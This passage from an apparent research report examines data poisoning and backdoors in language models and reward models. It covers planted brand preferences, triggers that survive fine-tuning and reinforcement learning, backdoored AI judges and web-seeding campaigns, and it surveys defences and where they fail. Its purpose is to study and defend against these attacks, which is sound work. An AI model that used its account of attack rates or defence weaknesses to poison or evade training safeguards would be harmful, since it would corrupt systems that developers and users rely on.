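Safety training directly contradicts the last behaviour, which may explain why it disappeared. The trigger still changed those models' output, often making it incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues think a more capable model might have learned the behaviour properly. The planted favouritism is the most relevant result for reward models because it is a preference and affects every user.

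Graf and colleagues tested a similar kind of favouritism with comment-style text and found that it faded after fine-tuning on clean conversations. They planted passages praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to statements that favoured the chosen company. At a rate of 0.1%, this share rose by 19 percentage points in a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 2.6 points of that rise remained after fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. The test had 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three points is hard to distinguish from zero.

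Even the lowest poisoning rate in that experiment, 0.001%, would be hard for a commenter to reach. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the attacker would need to plant 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 short comments. If comments reach the corpus from one page in 770, the attacker would have to try about 8 million randomly chosen pages to gain 2.3 points in the fine-tuned model.

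The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the command-running experiment, the attack's success rate after all later training rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. In the company experiment, larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning data seldom contains a planted trigger, but it contains many comparisons and recommendations, which could gradually override a planted opinion. Neither study tested this explanation, and their models also differed in size and training.

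A backdoor that seems to have disappeared can also return during later training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) reports that a behaviour planted during fine-tuning appeared in at most 0.2% of responses, and that reinforcement learning on clean data raised this to between 40% and 98% on the training prompts. The rate rose because the behaviour helped the model give correct answers, which earned more reward. Reinforcement learning should not amplify a backdoor that doesn't raise the reward.

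### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison image datasets, and found none. One domain that looked suspicious belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

The best-known case of seeding text involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin stories. In early 2025, the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that the network was flooding the web with these stories so that language models would use them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, according to a Czech blog post, Pepik Hipik & Knižní kočka's *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (2026). The intention to influence AI models seems reasonably well documented, but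 what the campaign achieved is much less clear.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot that repeats a false story may have just read it on a page it found, or may have learned it in training. A page can affect answers as soon as it is available to the search engine, and the effect ends when the search engine drops it. Changing the trained weights takes much longer, because the page has to get through a crawl, the filters and a full training run, but the change then stays in the model. In this report, "poisoning" refers only to changes to the weights.

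Recent audits mostly point to search as the way planted text reaches AI assistants' answers. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. Citing a source doesn't show that the assistant endorsed it.

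The Global Disinformation Index, a group that tracks disinformation, tested two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search finds little except the planted pages. According to its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% explicitly rejected them. Demos also described false stories placed on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find.

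These rates depend heavily on the questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits overstated the problem because they asked a few models a small number of questions. In their larger study, leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda than earlier work had suggested, and when they did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 70% figure, which applies only to topics that few reliable sources cover.

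There appears to be no confirmed case in which text planted on the web changed the weights of a major commercial model. To establish one, researchers would have to turn off the model's web search, ask about the planted claims, and compare the answers with those of a similar model trained before the pages appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers measure their own exposure by planting harmless backdoors in their large training runs at several rates and seeing which ones survive. No developer seems to have published the results of such a test on a leading model.

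## Does poison in pretraining text reach the reward model?

A reward model usually starts from the weights of a pretrained language model, so it starts with whatever that model learned from planted text. The planted association affects the reward model's scores only if it survives both the switch from writing text to scoring it and the training on annotated preferences. Reward models do inherit broad values from their base models. But no published experiment appears to have poisoned a pretraining corpus and then trained a reward model or an AI judge from the resulting language model, so the claim that a deliberate attack would work is still an inference.

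### What carries over from the base model

In the usual design, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes it, the small layer that produces the score replaces the language model's own output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the swap removes about 525 million parameters, adds 4,096 and leaves the other 7.5 billion as they were. The score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

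$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$$

where $h$ is the internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers, and $w$ is the new layer. Training adjusts both, but $h$ starts out as whatever pretraining made it.

This suggests how a planted opinion could reach the score. Suppose the base model has learned from planted pages that one brand of printer is reliable. Then $h$ may already represent a recommendation of that brand as a reliable one. Training on honest annotators' preferences fits $w$ to reward reliable recommendations in general, so responses that recommend the brand score higher even if no preference pair mentions it.

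Some reward models keep the language model's original output layer. For example, SSRM's two language models answer a multiple-choice question in words. Planted text would have a more direct way to influence such models, because they still express their judgements by predicting text.

### Inherited values: love and freedom

The best evidence of inheritance comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by Christian and colleagues. They tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half asked for the worst thing instead. They had the models score words from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values, then compared the rankings.

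The Llama models ranked words of agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than the Gemma models did, and words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper calls a medium effect. Even the Llama models, though, had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.67 against 2.33 on average). The Gemma models had five communion words there and no agency words.

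The ten public models don't allow a clean comparison of Gemma and Llama, because they came from only five developers and differed in size. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings, and used them to score every token in the vocabulary at regular intervals during training.

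With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed until about a third of the way through, and never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference.

Training on 100,000 pairs did not always close the gap between reward models built on different language models. The one built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two after training on the largest set. On the Skywork data, the gap seemed to widen. Christian and colleagues also scored two public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. Those models keep the language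 model's output layer and add a penalty that preserves its ability to write text. The penalty may also preserve the language model's values, though nobody has tested it separately.

These numbers are a problem for methods that save on annotation, because we can hardly rely on pseudo-labels to correct a bias that helped produce them. SSRM's Llama model, for example, started from 43,750 annotated pairs, and the rest of its labels were its own predictions.

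### A reward hidden in the difference between two models

Christian and colleagues found that the gap existed before any reward training. Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma already gave higher probabilities to the words that their reward models would later favour. They compared two language models across the whole vocabulary by treating the difference between the models as a reward model.

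The idea comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Suppose a developer trains a base model to earn a reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

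The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, such that training the first model on it would produce the second. If Gemma is the first model and Llama the second, the answers with the highest implicit reward are those whose probability under Llama is highest relative to their probability under Gemma.

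The raw ratio can give a high score to a token that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a trillion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. An answer whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 gets only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the junk token's score to almost nothing and gives the real answer a score of 0.48.

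With this correction, "Freedom" was the answer to the "greatest thing ever" question that most distinguished the 3-billion-parameter Llama from the smallest Gemma. "Love" was at the other end of the ranking, next to a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

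They also tested the score on a preference they had planted. They fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this model with the original, all ten words topped the list, provided the prompt format matched the training. So a log-ratio can register a planted preference as a reward. But they planted the preference by fine-tuning rather than through a pretraining corpus, and they did not build a reward model from the altered model.

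### A study in which the base model hardly mattered

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of responses and measured how the reward model's choice changed. Most of their training data came from Reddit forums where people ask for advice, with upvotes as preferences. Each forum supplied on the order of 10,000 examples, and they trained each reward model for one pass over the examples.

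The effect could be large. A Llama 2 model trained on the legal-advice forum preferred a response beginning "I am a woman." to the same response without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the statement to only the worse of two answers cut the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

Before reward training, the base models disagreed. When asked directly which response was better, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon-7B had the reverse preference. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models agreed on "woman" over "man" and, less clearly, on "black" over the other racial statements. On Anthropic's preference data, where machines wrote the responses, they tended to prefer no statement at all. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

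The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that preference training makes reward models built on different bases more alike. They differ on how much more alike the models become. Kumar and colleagues found that the models settled on the same direction after about 10,000 examples, while Christian and colleagues still measured a gap after 77,000 pairs. Agreeing on a direction is also a weaker test than closing a gap. On the legal-advice data, the average size of the gender effect still ranged from 0.36 to 0.48 across seven base models, out of a maximum of 0.5.

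Part of the initial disagreement may also be superficial. Kumar and colleagues measured the base models by asking them to pick response 1 or 2, and almost any training could remove a base model's tendencies in answering that kind of question.

The most interesting explanation is that the preference data contained more information about one subject than the other. Upvotes on personal advice may well reflect how readers react to statements about the writer, but few comparisons depend on whether an answer values freedom above love. If so, preference data overrides an inherited bias only on the subjects it covers. Neither study tested this, but running both measurements on the same reward models would take little effort.

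### From broad values to a planted preference

An inherited tilt towards freedom or love is very different from an attack. Nobody chose it, and it presumably reflects patterns spread across an enormous amount of text. An attacker controls a tiny part of the corpus and wants a specific effect, such as higher scores for one company's products. It took 250 documents to make models write gibberish, but we can't infer from that how many it would take to shift a reward model's scores.

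In the closest experiment with poisoned pretraining text, Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for products and false facts, which survived imitation training and DPO. They used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, and tested each with questions the model had not seen.

This result is close to the missing evidence, because DPO also learns from preferences, but DPO's implicit reward is based on a log-ratio, which measures only change from the base model. Suppose the poisoned base model is four times as likely to recommend HP printers as Epson ones, and DPO leaves those odds alone. The chatbot still favours HP by four to one, but the ratio of new to old probability is the same for both answers, so the implicit reward is neutral between the brands. A separate reward model instead computes its score directly from the internal state it inherits, without subtracting the base model's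 opinion.

*BadJudge* (2025) planted backdoors in language models that grade other models' answers. Poisoning 1% of a judge's training data with a one-token trigger tripled the score that the attacker's model received. Poisoning 10% of the data led safety judges to pass 89% of toxic prompts as harmless. But these attackers tampered directly with the judge's own training data and controlled the model being graded, and someone posting web pages can do neither.

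### Backdoors under a new output layer

Older evidence on whether a backdoor can survive the replacement of a model's output layer comes from classifiers, and involves attackers who publish a backdoored model for others to build on. Publishing a model gives an attacker far more control than planting text on the web would.

In *BadPre* (2021), the victim downloaded a backdoored pretrained model, added a new output layer and fine-tuned it on clean data for a task the attacker never saw. Inputs with the trigger were still likely to produce wrong answers, although longer fine-tuning generally restored some accuracy. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tied the trigger to the model's internal representation rather than to a label, so that any classifier using that representation would inherit the backdoor. It was harder to cause a particular wrong answer, because the classifier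 might assign inputs with the trigger to a class the attacker didn't want.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, measured how a backdoor affects a language model that is later adapted to other tasks. They trained four small models, including BERT and GPT-2, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with a backdoor that made the word "Trump" trigger a chosen verdict. They then removed the output layer, froze the rest and trained new layers for unrelated tasks. A BERT model with a backdoor for negative sentiment, once adapted to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, put 99.88% of the texts containing "Trump" in the class "Animal".

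The encyclopedia classifier sometimes chose a label related in meaning to the one the original backdoor produced for news articles. It chose "Company" for "Business" and "Athlete" for "Sports". But it chose "Animal" for "Sci/Tech", and Zhang, Shen and colleagues rule out similarity of meaning as the root cause.

Among their tasks, classifying sentences as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable most resembles reward modeling. The classifier labeled most triggered sentences acceptable if the original backdoor meant "positive", and unacceptable if it meant "negative", so approval in one task had carried over to another. This result comes from a single pair of backdoors in one small model, but an attacker would want a reward model to err in the same direction.

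An attacker can't easily control how the trigger affects the score. If the trigger shifts the internal state by $\delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The attacker influences $\delta$, but the developer's preference data determines $w$, so the score rises only if the shift happens to point towards something the annotators rewarded. A planted association with approval or quality is therefore more likely to raise the score than a planted command or a string of gibberish.

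The table sets out how close each experiment comes. None of them combines a poisoned corpus with a newly trained reward model.

| Experiment | What the researchers planted | Where they planted it | What they trained afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Nothing | – | Reward models | Broad values carry over |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences for products and false facts | 0.1% of the pretraining corpus | Chatbots, through imitation and DPO | Preferences survive |
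| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | A trigger tied to a verdict | The weights of a published model | Classifiers with a new output layer | Trigger still changes the output, often unpredictably |
| *BadJudge* | A trigger tied to high scores | 1% of the judge's training data | The judge itself | Attacker's score triples |

### What would make a planted association last?

The amount of contact with the preference data is probably the most important factor. Suppose a reward model has inherited a bonus of $b$ for responses that recommend a certain brand. As with the marker in the toy reward model, an annotation can reduce $b$ directly only if just one of its two responses recommends the brand. If the two are otherwise equally good and annotators have no favourite, the average pull towards zero is

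$$\sigma(b) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is 0.23 when $b$ is 1 and 0.06 when $b$ is 0.25, so a bias shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. Training on other pairs can still change weights that the bonus depends on. If one pair in 10,000 involves the brand, a set of 77,000 contains about eight such pairs. Words about love and success appear far more often, and training on 77,000 pairs did not erase the difference in how reward models rank them.

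A backdoor with a rare trigger avoids correction almost completely, because the trigger never appears in honest data. When Hu and colleagues tied their planted command to a rare string, the largest model produced it on 13.1% of prompts after imitation training, 13.8% after DPO on safety preferences and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. The attack was weak, but the clean preference data did not weaken it further. A rare trigger is also less likely to affect the reward model's score in a way that helps the attacker, because preference data never teaches the model to respond to it. A planted opinion about a well-known product is closer to the judgements a reward model learns to recognise, but honest comparisons can wear it down.

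The wording of the planted text also matters. Using a trigger made of ordinary text, Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the planted documents stated the trigger's meaning as a fact, but on only 3.2% when the documents were sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. They suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief about the world. If they are right, stated beliefs should also be more likely to survive a new output layer, because a reward model no longer writes responses but still relies on knowledge about the world.

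The effect of planted text can fade as pretraining continues. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of benchmark questions into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token continuation of pretraining. The models' scores on those benchmarks jumped and then fell, in some cases almost to where they would have been without the leak. If an attacker couldn't choose when a page appears in training, some of the planted text would come too early for its effect to last.

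It is less clear how easily reward training can overwrite a bias inherited from pretraining. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained reward models and language models on the same 1,000 poisoned preference pairs, which covered advice on subjects such as medicine and money, and the reward models were much more vulnerable. If 1,000 bad pairs can corrupt a reward model, a modest number of well-chosen honest pairs might also correct one, but nobody has tried this on an inherited bias.

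Unlike most of the other attacks, a poisoned corpus can reach the reward model and the policy together. If a developer builds both from the same base model, the policy may already recommend the planted brand and the reward model may score that recommendation highly, so reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit. Sanderson and colleagues had to use two separate poisoned datasets to poison both models. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, poisoned fine-tuning taught a model to consult a tool that the attacker controlled, and clean reinforcement learning strengthened that habit. During reinforcement learning, the model also picked up brand preferences from the tool's replies, and it kept them when it no longer used the tool.

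The missing experiment would not require pretraining a model, because Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints from their poisoning runs, including models with planted product preferences. Researchers could train reward models from the poisoned and clean versions on the same honest preference pairs, then compare the scores of recommendations that differ only in the brand name. Including 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 pairs that involve the brand would show how many are needed to remove the preference. Researchers should repeat each run several times, because the new output layer starts from random values, so a single run could favour either brand by chance.

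## Which defences work when there are no labels to check?

Nobody appears to have tested a defence on a reward model that labels its own training data, so the evidence comes from image classifiers, reward models trained on annotated pairs, and measurements of public datasets. Some defences should work on any kind of data, but others depend on properties of images that text doesn't have.

### Checking where the data came from

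Some defences work before training starts and don't require anyone to judge the content. Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers who distribute datasets as lists of web addresses include a cryptographic hash of every file they originally saw. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then discard files that have changed, including any that an attacker has put on an expired domain.

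Researchers examined ten datasets, and only the two oldest came with hashes. Most of the popular download scripts for those two never checked the hashes. The maintainers of six other datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a hash check to the download tool that made 75% of the requests to their domains.

Checking images against their original hashes can discard a lot of data, because any change to a file makes it fail. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. A developer who enforced the hashes would lose 62% of the available images, many of which probably failed only because of resizing or compression. Perceptual hashes tolerate such small changes, but an attacker can make a poisoned image that matches one. Preference datasets can avoid the problem because they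 are small enough to distribute as complete files. But a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the publisher recorded the hash, so it won't catch a pair that was already poisoned when its contributor submitted it.

Wikipedia's snapshots need a different fix, because the attacker's edit is live at the moment of copying. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit, and the share of articles protected would be about

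$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Based on past edits rather than a trial, the researchers estimate that lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%. An attacker could still target quiet articles, use many accounts to repeat an edit, or write something that looks acceptable to a human editor. A company that trains on public preference data could likewise wait a few weeks before using new contributions. The main drawback would be less current data.

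No such fix exists for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original and no editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different sites, but they leave the details to future work. They also propose public logs that would let anyone confirm that a publisher gave every user the same data. For a pool of responses, a record of who supplied each pair would let a developer remove everything from a source that turned out to be malicious, though it would not identify poison.

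### Searching the pool

Removing duplicates takes away only a small advantage from an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues' backdoor attack against UDA on CIFAR-10 succeeded 81.5% of the time without duplicates and 84.3% of the time when they planted several copies of the same images.

Clustering worked much better against the chain of blended images. Carlini repeatedly merged the most similar images into groups, and the planted images ended up together in the largest group. Deleting that group stopped the attack. However, the method needs a measure of similarity that suits the attack. Carlini expects that shifting the planted images slightly or changing their colours would defeat it.

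A pool of preference pairs would be harder to search this way, because planted pairs can cover any subject and share only the marker. The largest cluster in an unpoisoned pool might be questions about programming. Content filters have a similar weakness, because a marker contains nothing harmful to block. The answer-format filter for majority-vote training failed once the planted prompts had numerical answers.

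### Watching predictions change during training

Carlini's most successful defence relies on how the label spreads along a chain of planted blends. The predicted label of an ordinary unlabeled image depends a little on each of many other images. A planted blend gets its label mostly from the blends next to it, so the model's predictions for it closely follow its predictions for those neighbours.

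To detect this, Carlini recorded the classifier's predictions for every unlabeled image after each of $K$ epochs. The change in the prediction for image $u$ after epoch $k$ is

$$\partial f_k(u) = f_{k+1}(u) - f_k(u)$$

Let $\mu_u^{(a,b)}$ be the list of these changes from epoch $a$ to epoch $b$, followed by the prediction at epoch $b$. The influence of $u$ on another image $v$ is then

$$\text{Influence}(u,v) = \left\| \mu_u^{(0,\,K-2)} - \mu_v^{(1,\,K-1)} \right\|^2$$

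The formula compares each change in the prediction for $u$ with the change for $v$ one epoch later, and a small result means a strong influence. Suppose the probability of "bird" for $u$ rises by 0.2 and then by 0.4. If the probability for $v$ rises by the same amounts an epoch later, these changes add nothing to the total. If it instead falls by 0.1 and then rises by 0.1, they add $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$.

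Carlini averaged this number over each image's five closest neighbours. In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, the mean was about 0.02 for clean images and 0.00003 for planted ones. Every planted image was below 0.0002, and a cutoff could separate the two groups perfectly, as it could in the other runs where the attack succeeded. When the attack failed, the test still flagged every planted image, along with 0.1% of the clean ones. Removing those clean images made no significant difference to accuracy.

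The defence roughly doubles the amount of training, because the developer trains once to find the poison and again without it. The clean images that came closest to being flagged as poison were near-duplicates, because the model's predictions on them naturally change together. Carlini warns that future attacks will probably defeat the defence, and he offers it as a baseline rather than a solution.

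Applying the test to SSRM would take a lot of computation. SSRM labels its pool only three times, so the developer would have to record predictions much more often. Recording predictions for 656,000 pairs twenty times would take about 13 million predictions. If a prediction takes a third as much computation as a training step on the same pair, this is equivalent to training on 4.4 million pairs, more than five times the training in the whole SSRM procedure.

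The test might also miss a target-class backdoor, because the classifier can label those planted pictures correctly from their ordinary features.

### Why a high loss is a poor warning sign

Other defences use the loss on each example. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples whose loss falls unusually fast, since a trigger should be easy to learn. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tried it on FixMatch and CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 89.3% of the time, compared with 88.1% without the defence. The heavy cropping and recolouring in semi-supervised training kept the losses on planted and clean images almost the same.

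Wu and colleagues tested defences on actual reward models, though against flipped labels. One method trained a model, removed the pairs with the highest loss and trained again. Another looked for pairs with unusual features. A third, ALIBI, used differential privacy, which limits how much any one label can affect the result. None significantly affected the attack against the language reward model, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. ALIBI did better on product recommendations, where it reduced the success rate of an attack that poisoned 10% of the data from 100% to about 60%. Wang, Wu and colleagues, whose attack made chatbots write longer answers, considered only a basic loss filter and called defence a challenging open problem.

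Loss filters should do even worse on pseudo-labels. In the toy reward model described earlier, the planted pair has a confidence of 0.88, which gives a loss of 0.13. An honest pair that barely passes the 0.8 threshold has a loss of 0.22. A filter that removes the pairs with the highest loss would therefore remove the honest pair before the planted one.

### Purifying the pool

Later defences for semi-supervised learning alter all the unlabeled images in the hope of destroying the trigger, instead of trying to find the planted images. UPure, the method in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, separates each image into coarse shapes and fine detail, adds noise to the fine detail, and puts the image back together. It needs no clean labeled data beyond what the classifier already uses.

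UPure reduced the attack's success rate from 97.5% to zero with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell from 92.8% to 91.1%. It was less reliable with ReMixMatch, where the backdoor still worked 29.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it stopped the attack on ReMixMatch, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 61.8%.

Wang, Geng and colleagues combine three steps in a defence called Backdoor Invalidator. They blur the images. Early in training, they teach the classifier which classes an unlabeled image does not belong to instead of which one it does, which makes it harder for the classifier to link the trigger to a single class. Later, they blend unlabeled images with labeled ones from other classes, so that the trigger appears alongside many labels. The table shows how each step affected FixMatch under an attack with a grid-like trigger.

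| Steps used | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 71.1% |
| Blurring | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.2% | 59.4% |
| Learning what an image is not | 1.2% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Blending | 26.7% | 93.9% | 53.8% | 70.4% |
| All three | 2.5% | 93.4% | 3.2% | 65.4% |

The defence lowers accuracy on clean data by almost six points on CIFAR-100 and only slightly on CIFAR-10, despite the abstract's claim that it does not sacrifice this accuracy.

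Both methods work because successful triggers for these classifiers tend to be fine, repeating patterns. Text has no fine detail that a developer can blur without changing words. The closest equivalent is having a language model rewrite every response, which would probably remove an unusual turn of phrase. It would do less against a planted opinion, since about two-thirds of planted claims survived rewriting in experiments by Graf and colleagues. Rewriting could also erase real differences in quality between the two responses.

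The second step of Backdoor Invalidator has no useful equivalent for preference pairs. Ruling out "cat" for an image still leaves a CIFAR-10 classifier with nine other classes. A preference pair has only two responses, so ruling out B as the better one is the same as training the reward model to prefer A.

### Limiting what one source can do

A developer can also design the training to limit the effect of planted data that gets through. Buying more annotations is the simplest option, but it is unreliable. Shejwalkar and colleagues' backdoor worked more than 70% of the time at every number of labeled images they tested. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell and then rose as they added labels. The content of the annotations may matter more than their number. In the toy model, about 50 annotated pairs with the marker on the worse response could counteract 656 planted ones, but the developer would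 have to guess the marker. PerSPL's calibration on annotated data has a similar weakness, because it can't catch a marker that no annotated response contains.

Caps on each contributor's share are easier to apply. Wu and colleagues attacked a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs and point out that only 70 annotators produced it, so four dishonest ones could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. They recommend using many annotators, each with a small share, and taking a majority vote on every comparison. A pool of unlabeled pairs can have a cap too, but how well the cap works depends on how hard it is to open an account. With a limit of 100 pairs per contributor, an attacker would need only seven accounts to plant 656 pairs.

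Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend keeping the reward model's training data separate from the examples that the policy imitates, especially if either comes from public sources. Their attack poisoned both datasets. Separating them would make it harder for a single planted text to teach the policy a behaviour and also make the reward model favour that behaviour. An attacker with access to both datasets could still poison both.

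### Voting between separately trained models

Partition voting comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a certain size, while most defences are only known to work against the attacks their designers tried. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a hash function assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups. A separate model learns from each group, and the models vote on every prediction. A planted example enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

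Suppose a developer trains 101 reward models this way, and 70 of them prefer response A while 31 prefer B. If an attacker plants 19 pairs in 19 different groups and flips a vote with each, A still wins by 51 to 50. A twentieth pair could reverse the result. In general, if the winner leads by $g$ votes among an odd number of models, the result is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{g-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

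planted pairs, whatever they contain. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, as long as adding the trigger to a test input has no effect on models trained without poison.

The guarantees are modest for anything harder than recognising handwritten digits. On MNIST, a dataset of such digits, *Deep Partition Aggregation* guarantees at least half of its test predictions against more than 500 planted images, but on CIFAR-10 it does so against only nine. A guarantee against 656 planted pairs would require at least 1,313 reward models, all agreeing. If they divided SSRM's data, each would have about 33 annotated pairs and 500 unlabeled ones, far too few for the method as published. However, the proof assumes that one planted pair is enough to change a model's vote, and a real attacker would probably need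 many more.

The groups don't overlap, so training all the models takes about as much computation as training one model on everything. Using them takes more computation, because every response needs 101 scores instead of one. Developers could reduce this by training thin scoring layers on a single frozen language model, as PerSPL does, but then all the scoring layers would share whatever the frozen model had learned from its own training data. The guarantee covers only the examples that the developer divides into groups, so it doesn't protect against a poisoned pretraining corpus.

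Self-training can void the guarantee. The proof holds if each model labels only its own group's unlabeled pairs and never learns from another group. A developer might instead use the ensemble's vote as the pseudo-label, since it is probably more accurate. A planted pair could then change one model, tip a few close votes, and alter the labels that all 101 models learn from in the next round. The same could happen if a single model trained on the whole pool produced the pseudo-labels.

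The semi-supervised version of *Deep Partition Aggregation* doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees protection only against an attacker who flips labels. Each voting model learns from one group's labels and from the entire unlabeled set, so someone who plants unlabeled text could affect every model at once.

Partition voting would be more practical if models learned better from small datasets. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), a model that learns from fewer examples can tolerate more poison, because each voter needs less data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives a related guarantee against attackers who adjust their poison while a model is learning, and applies it to a very simple reward model, a linear score computed from BERT's features. That model learns from helpfulness ratings, so this test doesn't involve unlabeled data either.

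### Auditing the finished reward model

The usual final check is to test the reward model on held-out annotated comparisons. This will reveal widespread damage, but poisoned reward models in earlier experiments kept their normal accuracy when the trigger was absent. If a marker distinguishes the two responses in one pair out of 10,000, a test the size of RewardBench would contain an average of 0.3 such pairs. Developers can also compare the scores of responses that are identical except for the marker, but only if they already suspect that particular marker.

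Interpretability tools may help find features that nobody thought to test. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 annotated safety pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, each ideally understandable to a person, with only a few active at once.

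They then looked for features that were more active in one kind of response than in the other. If $h_i^+$ is the total activity of feature $i$ in the chosen responses and $h_i^-$ its total in the rejected ones, its contrast score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average total activity of a feature. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They used these features to score every preference pair, removed the pairs that seemed to teach safety least, and trained new reward models on the rest.

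Removing 4% of the pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety category from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing random pairs left the smaller model's accuracy between 91.2% and 93.0%, so the gain is probably more than noise. But nobody had poisoned this data, so the experiment shows that the scores can be used to find unhelpful pairs in an ordinary dataset, which is easier than finding pairs that an attacker designed to look good.

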